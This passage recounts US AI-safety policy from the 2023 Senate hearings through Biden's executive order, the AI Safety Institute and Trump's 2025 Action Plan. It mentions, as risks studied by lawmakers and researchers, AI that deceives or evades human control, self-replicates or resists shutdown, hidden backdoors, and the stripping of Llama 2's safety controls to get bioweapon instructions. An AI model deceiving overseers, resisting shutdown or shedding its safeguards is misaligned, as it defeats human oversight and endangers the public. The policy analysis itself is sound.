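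Kennedy came closest to raising extinction directly when he asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology "to kill all of us", a scenario of misuse rather than loss of control. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, later listed the harms he had heard about: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinion, and damage to elections. Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk".

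Hawley asked about the pause. Marcus had signed the letter, though "spiritually, not literally", and wanted to delay mass release but not research. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so within six months, but he thought safety tests mattered more than a pause of fixed length. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Blumenthal, who had put a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute into the hearing record, warned that foreign adversaries would not wait. "Nobody's pausing," Booker said. Less than eight weeks after the letter's date, no member of the subcommittee visibly supported its main demand.

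### The July hearing

When the subcommittee took up the subject again on July 25, Blumenthal this time spoke of AI that might replicate itself or resist being turned off, and of "potentially even human extinction". The transcript of his opening statement is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's second volume titled *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He still counted job losses among the worst nightmares, but by then he had read the written testimony of three witnesses who took catastrophic risk seriously: Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

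Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. He said that some steps in making them require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that the scarcity of this expertise helps to prevent attacks. In a six-month study with biosecurity experts, Anthropic had found that existing AI tools could supply some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk, based on "a straightforward extrapolation" of progress, that AI could supply all of them within two to three years, allowing many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. He said all the officials Anthropic had briefed found the results "disquieting".

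The warning therefore had two parts, a finding about the models of 2023 and a forecast about later ones. Senators could not check the finding because Anthropic had not published the details, which might have helped an attacker. The forecast assumed that models would keep improving at a similar pace, and it mattered less if attackers mainly lacked laboratory skill rather than information. In January 2024 RAND published the results of an exercise in which teams planned biological attacks with and without a chatbot. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. This was evidence against a large effect from the models then available, but not against the forecast.

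In May 2025, slightly before the period Amodei had named, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. This supports the direction of his forecast, but Anthropic was again judging its own product, and it did not show that the model supplies every missing step.

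Amodei asked the Senate to secure the supply chain for chips and models, require safety tests before release, and pay for research on testing. He wanted the research because, he admitted, developers could not yet reliably find every dangerous behavior in a model before releasing it.

Bengio and Russell explained how people could lose control of AI. Bengio said he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. He feared that a system might develop strategies that conflicted with human values, even if nobody intended it to. He thought the danger depended on who had access to a system, how well its goals matched its makers' intentions, how capable it was, and how much it could affect the world. He wanted developers to be licensed. Because he expected some of them to evade any rule,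 he also wanted secure laboratories under international oversight to study defenses against rogue AI.

In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell described his field's central problem as how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". He began with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and regretted it. Russell argued that a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal will likewise produce results its owners regret, and that the results will be worse the more capable the machine is. His example was social media software that companies had trained to maximize clicks, and which learned to do so by manipulating users. Language models add a further difficulty because their makers do not know what goals the models have. In Russell's view, the models probably absorb human goals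 as they learn to imitate people.

He proposed an automatic shutdown for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. If developers said they could not prevent dangerous behavior, he thought that was a reason to keep the product off the market.

The senators' first questions were mostly about subjects other than catastrophic risk. Blumenthal asked about election interference, Hawley about Google's stake in Anthropic, and Amy Klobuchar about scams and fake political videos. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that a country singer building a Spotify playlist had to refresh it 13 times before a song by a woman came up. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, published by Blumenthal's office, also put election security first. Yet people who followed catastrophic risk closely thought the hearing was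 a breakthrough. *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was planned as a collection of a few quotations about existential risk but grew because there were so many.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On September 8 Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. The body would run a licensing system and could audit the companies. The framework combined Altman's approach with part of Montgomery's by covering both powerful models and risky uses.

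Other parts of the framework also closely matched what was said at the hearings. In May, Hawley had doubted that an agency would stay independent and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" The framework included a right to sue. It also denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, as the two senators had already proposed in a separate bill. It called for limits on sending advanced models and chips to China and other adversaries, in line with Amodei's advice about the supply chain.

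The July witnesses mostly strengthened a plan that Blumenthal, the chair, had already settled on. He listed licensing, outside audits and a new agency in his opening statement. Bengio and Russell then endorsed licensing, which Altman had suggested and Graham had pressed for in May.

The subcommittee discussed the framework on September 12 with Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of Nvidia and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). Smith supported licensing for advanced models in risky uses. Dally dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. Hartzog feared that Congress would settle for half measures, such as transparency rules, that did not reduce the companies' power. The senators did not turn the framework into a bill that year, so they did not have to decide which models would need a license or where the new body would sit.

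### Nine meetings behind closed doors

The day after that hearing, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first of nine AI Insight Forums. He thought ordinary hearings were too slow for the subject and wanted senators to learn from many experts at once. He ran the forums with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, whose offices all hosted fellows with outside funding who worked on AI or related subjects.

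More than 60 senators came to the first forum. The guests included Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Bill Gates, as well as union leaders and civil rights advocates. Schumer said every guest raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. That agreement meant little, because nobody had to say what the role should be. People in the room told the press about a sharper exchange between Zuckerberg and Tristan Harris, a critic of technology companies. Harris said his team had removed the safety controls from Meta's openly available Llama 2 model for about $800 and obtained instructions for a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that people could already find such information on the internet.

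Later forums covered innovation, work, high-risk uses, elections, privacy and copyright. The eighth, on December 6, was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The majority leader had set aside a meeting for loss of control, which a senator had raised in 2016 with a joke about Skynet. The ninth forum, on national security, also took place on December 6.

Bengio and Russell attended the doomsday forum, as did Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI and Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI. In his written statement, Bourgon argued for domestic rules, an international coalition and controls on advanced chips. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, found the extinction scenarios vague and worried more about rules that would hurt open source developers. Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society wanted Congress to start from harms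 people were already suffering. They disagreed about what counts as evidence. Bourgon thought the government had to act before a dangerous system existed, while Ng wanted someone to explain concretely how such a system would kill people.

Critics objected to the format from the start. The press and public could not attend, and at the first forum senators could not question the guests directly. Hawley called the forum a giant cocktail party for big technology companies. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that billionaires were lobbying the Senate in private. Schumer replied that people would speak more freely without cameras.

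He had a point, since senators may admit confusion more readily in private. Schumer's office also published many of the guests' written statements, but these were prepared beforehand and don't show how anyone answered a challenge. The public knows that Blumenthal linked Altman's warning to jobs, and that Marcus objected, because a stenographer recorded the exchange. No public transcript exists to show whether a senator made the same mistake in December. The four senators later drew on the forums for a policy roadmap.

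### Did companies want rules that would shut out rivals?

In May Richard Durbin, the chair of the Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". This raised the suspicion that the companies expected to benefit from regulation. Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured", meaning that they come to serve the industries they supervise. Marcus warned that rules could become so burdensome "that only the big players" could follow them.

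The economic argument, which critics of the AI fellowships also made later that year, is that licensing favors the companies already in the lead. Developers who publish their models would find a license especially hard to obtain, because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model that others have downloaded. The leading companies had reason to worry about these competitors. A Google researcher argued in a memo leaked in May 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open source developers. That autumn Ng and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly accused large companies of using fear of extinction to win rules against open source.

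There is also evidence against the charge. Altman told the subcommittee that regulatory pressure "should be on us" and on Google, and that start-ups and open source projects needed room to develop. His concern also predated his commercial interest. He had written about superhuman machines in 2015, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had warned Congress about general AI in 2018, when the organization was a nonprofit with little to sell. Bengio and Russell, who did not run AI companies, also supported licensing.

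None of this rules out mixed motives. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the preachers who wanted bars closed on Sundays for moral reasons and the smugglers who profited from the closures. Large companies also disagreed about the rules, and each took a position that suited its business. OpenAI, which kept its best models private, favored licenses for powerful models. IBM, which sold AI tools to other businesses, wanted rules on how AI was used. Meta published its models and opposed limits on doing so.

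The companies' responses to actual bills are better evidence of their views on regulation than their statements in hearings. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. It applied to the largest developers and spared nearly all start-ups, much as Altman had recommended. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should be federal. Google and Meta also opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous".

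OpenAI dropped its support for licensing just as cheap open models from China were becoming serious competitors, when a barrier would have been most useful. That makes it less likely that the company wanted licensing in order to shut out rivals. But the record also fits badly with the view that Altman meant what he said in 2023 and stuck to it. He may have changed his mind as competition with China intensified and a new administration opposed regulation. A less generous explanation is that asking for rules is easy while no bill exists. Blumenthal described that habit at the May hearing, when he recalled industries that told Congress, "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules", though he thought the witnesses in front of him were different.

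Anthropic's conduct was closer to its testimony. It asked California to weaken SB 1047, got many of the changes it wanted, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In September 2025 it endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such plans, so the law required little change from it and held its competitors to a similar standard. Its support is consistent both with sincerely wanting competitors to be safer and with wanting to raise their costs.

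## 2023 to 2024: an executive order, and no statute

While the Senate was still hearing witnesses, the White House looked for steps it could take without a new law. On July 21, 2023, it announced eight voluntary commitments on AI safety from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The companies promised to test their systems for biological, cybersecurity and societal risks before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Voluntary Commitments from Artificial Intelligence Companies to Manage AI Risks*. They also agreed to guard model weights as core intellectual property and to publish reports on what their systems could and could not do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

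Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) described the commitments as non-binding. They applied mostly to future models more powerful than any already released, so GPT-4 was exempt. Some called for outside oversight, according to PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), but no agency was responsible for checking whether the companies complied. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, but this would have been an indirect way to enforce a commitment to test for biological weapons risks.

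The administration presented the commitments as a first step. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation, but only the order followed.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. It covered immigration, civil rights, workers and consumer protection as well as catastrophic risk. The provisions on catastrophic risk are mainly in Section 4, which RAND staff had helped to draft.

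*Executive Order 14110* (2023) introduced the term "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example wrote into a legal definition the fear of losing control, which officials had distanced themselves from in 2016.

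For the power to demand information from companies, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industrial production for national defense and collect information from industry. Within 90 days, the secretary of commerce had to require companies that were developing dual-use foundation models, or intended to, to report on:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers
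- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behavior

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real events, or replicate itself. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

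These provisions only required companies to report information. The order did not make a company run any particular test, and it gave officials no power to stop a release if the results were alarming. Altman had asked the Senate for a license that an agency could refuse or revoke, but no existing law clearly allowed the president to create one.

Some Republicans and conservative groups objected to the order's reporting rules, arguing that Congress had meant the Defense Production Act for emergencies and military supplies, not for supervising software. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

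### Which models had to report

The order used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations to determine which companies the rules covered, until the Commerce Department replaced it. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>.

A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For a model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters trained on 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, this gives

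6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations,

so its developer must report. If the developer stops at 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, the total is 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the threshold does not apply, though the two models would be almost equally capable.

The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that speed, the training run in the example would take about 12 days, though a month is more realistic because clusters usually run well below their maximum. The two thresholds were reasonably consistent, since the smallest reportable cluster could train the smallest reportable model within a few weeks.

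Compute has practical advantages as a legal trigger. A company can estimate it before training starts, when the model's dangerous abilities cannot yet be measured. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold affects a handful of wealthy companies but not universities or small start-ups. Officials can check a company's figures against its purchases of chips and electricity. For several years, models trained with more compute had also generally been more capable. The general threshold was about five times the outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so the administration was regulating the next generation of models.

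Critics thought compute was a poor proxy for danger. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Developers can make a model more capable without adding much to the training compute the order counted. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers, or have a model use more computation on each question after training, as OpenAI did with its o1 model that September.

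The best example is V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, yet V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many tests.

The order's threshold is a poor measure of which models are dangerous, since harmless models can fall above it and dangerous ones below. It works better as a way for officials to choose which developers to ask for test results, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some extra paperwork. The main weakness is that it misses dangerous models below the threshold, and the order addressed this only by telling the Commerce Department to update the criteria regularly.

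The lower threshold, for biological models, was already within reach of a start-up. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, a protein model released in June 2024, used about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. But the number of operations is a crude guide to biological danger, because a small model trained on data about human viruses could be more worrying than a much larger one trained on harmless proteins.

### Screening orders for DNA

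Someone who wants to build a virus from a published genetic sequence usually has to buy pieces of synthetic DNA from a company. Many suppliers already checked orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but no federal law required it. Biden's order gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for screening sequences and customers. After another 180 days, agencies that fund life-sciences research were to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework.

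The screening requirement needed no new legislation, because agencies can attach conditions to their own grants. Screening would also keep dangerous materials hard to get no matter how capable AI models became. But buyers with private money could still use suppliers that did not screen. The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might help people make weapons, and the Pentagon to commission a study of AI and biology from the National Academies.

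### The AI Safety Institute

Much of the technical work fell to NIST, a measurement agency with little experience testing frontier models. On November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that the Commerce Department would set up an AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST. Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the executive order. In April 2024, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for his work on loss of control, became its head of AI safety. VentureBeat had reported in March that some NIST employees objected to his expected appointment because of his ties to effective altruism.

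AISI was small and had no power to compel anyone. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024, while Britain had given its equivalent an initial £100 million. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give AISI access to major new models before and after release. AISI and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published their findings. These were the first such tests by the federal government, but they covered only two companies, both of which had volunteered and could withdraw.

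On October 24, 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum that made AISI the government's main contact with AI companies on safety testing. The executive order had called for the memorandum within 270 days, and it came about three months late. It required AISI to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests were to examine whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, or automate the creation of other models with such abilities. The Department of Energy would lead classified testing for nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency would lead it for cyber risks. A companion framework required a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

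Most of the memorandum was about adopting AI. It urged agencies to use AI for national security and keep ahead of foreign adversaries, as UTC's *House releases Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Task Force report* (2024) noted. Military adoption and safety testing had partly the same justification, since a government that relies on a model has its own reasons to know how it fails.

None of this had a secure legal basis. A bill to write AISI into law passed the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024, and that October more than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to do so. Neither chamber held a floor vote on the bill. Industry opposition therefore cannot fully explain Congress's failure to legislate, because many companies asked for this law.

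### Four senators propose a license

On April 16, 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) published a framework. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, they called it the first in Congress to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced AI. It was far narrower than the Blumenthal–Hawley plan of the previous autumn and left out facial recognition, lawsuits and consumer protection.

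The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), available in full in AGORA, used the order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a frontier model, protect the model against theft, and obtain a license before releasing it. Licenses would come in tiers, so a low-risk model could be open source while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. The senators didn't settle on an oversight body, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of agencies like the one that reviews foreign investments.

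The framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King described the threat as foreign adversaries, terrorists and other bad actors, and left out loss of control. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI welcomed the framework but asked the senators to broaden it, arguing that a highly capable autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people. The language of foreign adversaries and terrorists was familiar to Reed, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and a test for misuse is easier to imagine. Examiners can check whether a model gives useful instructions for making nerve gas, but it is much harder to establish that the model will still obey its operators next year.

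### The Senate roadmap

The framework was addressed to Schumer's working group, which was about to publish its conclusions from the nine forums. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out on May 15. In the introduction, the four senators listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the reasons they had come together. But they gave the forum on that subject the milder title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" and did not propose a license or a regulator.

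The bipartisan Senate AI working group recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defense, a figure from the National Security Commission on AI, and also wanted money for the AI Safety Institute. On risk, the senators urged companies not to release systems that failed to meet industry standards, and asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release. They preferred rules based on a model's capabilities, and would base rules on compute or parameter count only where tests could not yet measure those capabilities directly.

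The senators wanted committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely it was and how great its risks would be, and then develop a policy on it. They noted that experts did not agree on a definition, so a committee that followed these steps in order could spend years on the first one.

Civil rights groups and former Biden advisers reacted angrily to the roadmap. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collects their responses. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, called the forums a "stalling tactic". The law professor Spencer Overton noted that the word "bias" appears only three times, twice in the appendix. IBM's chief executive, however, praised the roadmap and promised to help carry it out.

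People who worried about catastrophe were not much happier. The Center for AI Policy complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that the roadmap "has no destination". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was pleased that the senators had recognized the risks of general AI but wanted faster action. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), he compared the United States unfavorably with Europe. The institute also warned that leaving the details to committees might delay a law until it was too late to help.

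The roadmap put research spending and competition with China ahead of both extinction risk and present harms, and neither concern got an enforceable rule. This is some evidence against the claim that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms. Advocates for both concerns wanted companies to prove that their products were safe before release, though they had different dangers in mind and seldom campaigned together.

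The committees had little reason to hurry. Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule but had no bill of his own to put on it, and it was an election year. Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024) judged comprehensive legislation unlikely in that Congress. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, written from a free-market perspective, saw the lack of any consensus on how to govern AI as a deeper obstacle. The senators had settled on more money and further study, which nearly everyone could accept.

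### The House task force

The House's bipartisan AI task force published a 253-page report on December 17, 2024, six weeks after Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress. Led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, the task force made 66 findings and 89 recommendations. It favored having existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, with Congress filling gaps as they appeared.

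*Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collects 15 responses. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, praised the task force for rejecting "AI doom" scenarios and putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative ones. The Center for AI Policy, which existed to prevent catastrophes, also commended the report, citing its acknowledgment that some risks are "truly new for AI" and its support for more research and testing. Both groups could find something to like because the task force had left the question of frontier models largely open.

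Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected to an approach that mostly dealt with harms after they happened. The approach suits medical software, which the Food and Drug Administration already reviews. But no agency is obviously responsible for a general-purpose model that could help with a pathogen, a cyberattack and a tax return. The Gladstone team had met the same problem when it looked for an office to brief. The task force was firmer about military uses, recommending "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, according to The Washington Times (2024). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that the task force had avoided the biggest unanswered question, what to do about the growing number of state AI laws.

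### A bill in the last two weeks

Two days later Romney's group, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned its framework into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with $50 million and a director confirmed by the Senate.

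The sponsors dropped the word "license" and the requirement to give notice before training, but kept the power to block a model's release. A developer would test its own model with an evaluation the office had designed (FedScoop called it a "take-home test") and submit the results. The office could then take up to 90 days to review the model, and could prohibit its release if the developer had not done enough to address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day.

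The office would compare each model with a baseline, defined as what a person could do without access to a frontier model covered by the bill. This was a sensible answer to the objection that information about weapons is already available elsewhere. But models trained below the compute threshold would be part of the baseline, so as they became more capable, a larger model would, oddly, appear to add less danger.

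Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, wrote that it would guard against "misuse and misalignment" (MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). The bill's text gives little support for the claim about misalignment. It barred the office from requiring tests for anything except weapons and cyber risks, so a tendency to deceive overseers would have mattered only if it made one of those risks worse. Otherwise, the office could only study "unforeseen challenges" and report on them every two years. Unlike Biden's order, the bill could have stopped a release, but it did not cover the evasion of human control as a separate risk, which the order had included.

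AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no action on the bill after it was introduced on December 19 and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill expired with that Congress on January 3, 2025, when Romney also left the Senate. The committee's next chair was Ted Cruz, a critic of Biden's order.

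## 2025: safety policy is withdrawn and returns as national security

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he canceled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He opened the document by attacking diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", and gave no specific reason for revoking the AI order.

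Trump gave his reasons three days later in a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Until those changes were final, agencies were to grant every available exemption. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (White House, 2025), accused Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and of threatening the country's technological lead.

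The parts of Biden's order that dealt with catastrophic risk required a handful of companies to send in reports, so "control" is a strong word for them. In July 2025 the Trump administration made the more careful complaint that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That complaint had some basis, because Romney's bill of December 2024 used the order's compute threshold to decide which models the government could block.

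The revocation ended the reporting duty but did not affect the AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, because those were voluntary. Trump also kept the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in force, as he told the Speaker of the House in March. Biden had based his planned rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies on that emergency, so a later president could propose them again without a new law.

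### Vance in Paris

On February 11 Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris, the successor to a 2023 meeting in Britain on AI safety. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated the speech as a break with European governments. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

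Vance also repeated an old suspicion about regulation, saying that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That is a sensible question, but incumbents were backing away from such requests, and Sam Altman dropped his support for licensing three months later. A company's motives for warning about a danger also don't determine whether the danger is real.

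Near the end of his speech, Vance said this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", a line quoted in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025). He had already named the concerns he would keep, saying the administration would protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and stop hostile governments from acquiring capabilities that threatened Americans.

### The AI Safety Institute loses the word "safety"

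Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied the same distinction to the AI Safety Institute, announcing on June 3 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". He promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

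CAISI stayed within NIST and kept much of the institute's work. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of models for national security risks. Lutnick also gave it new jobs, including comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The most important change was the kind of risk CAISI would look for. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That wording suited weapons better than loss of control, which is much harder to demonstrate in advance. Biden's order, by contrast, had directed the Energy Department to build tests that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do, according to the Federal Register.

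Lutnick wanted CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, where a foreign developer might have planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how a model acts). The Commerce Department in 2025 treated deception mainly as something a foreign government might plant in a model, whereas the White House in 2023 had treated it as something any powerful model might learn.

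Observers disagreed about how much the institute's mission had changed with its name. MacKenzie, whose group had supported Romney's bill, described the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. CAISI's list of tasks supports MacKenzie's view for work on weapons and cyberattacks, and Carvao's for work on loss of control.

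### The AI Action Plan

Trump's January order had given his advisers 180 days to write a plan for AI dominance. The White House published the plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on July 23 under the title "Winning the Race". The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in its 28 pages, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, but the plan still covers much of the subject, mostly under national security.

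| Subject | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information from developers | Mandatory reports on large training runs, security and test results | No reporting duty |
| Tests for weapons and cyber risks | Developers report their own results, and the Energy Department builds its own tests | CAISI tests models in partnership with developers |
| Loss of control | Part of the definition of a dangerous model, and developers report any tests for self-replication | Not named as a risk, but research on interpretability and control is a priority |
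| Synthetic DNA | Federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that follow a screening framework, and a supplier's own attestation can be enough | A similar condition, with enforcement instead of attestation |
| Models with open weights | A study of risks and benefits | Federal encouragement |
| Theft of models | Developers report how they protect model weights | Agencies help developers protect their technology |

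On testing, Trump's advisers accepted the central claim that Dario Amodei had made to the Senate in 2023. They wrote that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the ...", and named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They also gave a reason for testing that suited a policy of dominance, which was that American companies were ahead, so foreign adversaries would likely soon have models with the same dangers. Even an official who cared only about China would therefore want to test American models. But the government could test a model only if its developer agreed.

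The plan was clearly stricter than the order only on biosecurity. Besides enforcement, the White House wanted DNA suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, so that a buyer turned away by one company could not simply go to another. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, put these provisions first. The government was slower to carry them out. In May 2025 Trump had told his science office to revise or replace the existing screening framework within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline.

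The plan came closest to addressing loss of control in its passage on research. It acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed a program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, to study interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail. The safety section of Biden's order had nothing comparable.

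The stated purpose was military: commanders cannot rely on an unpredictable system when lives are at stake, so understanding AI better would let them use it more. Researchers who fear losing control of AI want many of the same results. For example, a method that reveals why a targeting system misfired might also reveal that a model is deceiving its developers. But the two purposes call for different responses if the research fails, and the plan did not suggest that a company should hold back a model it could not understand.

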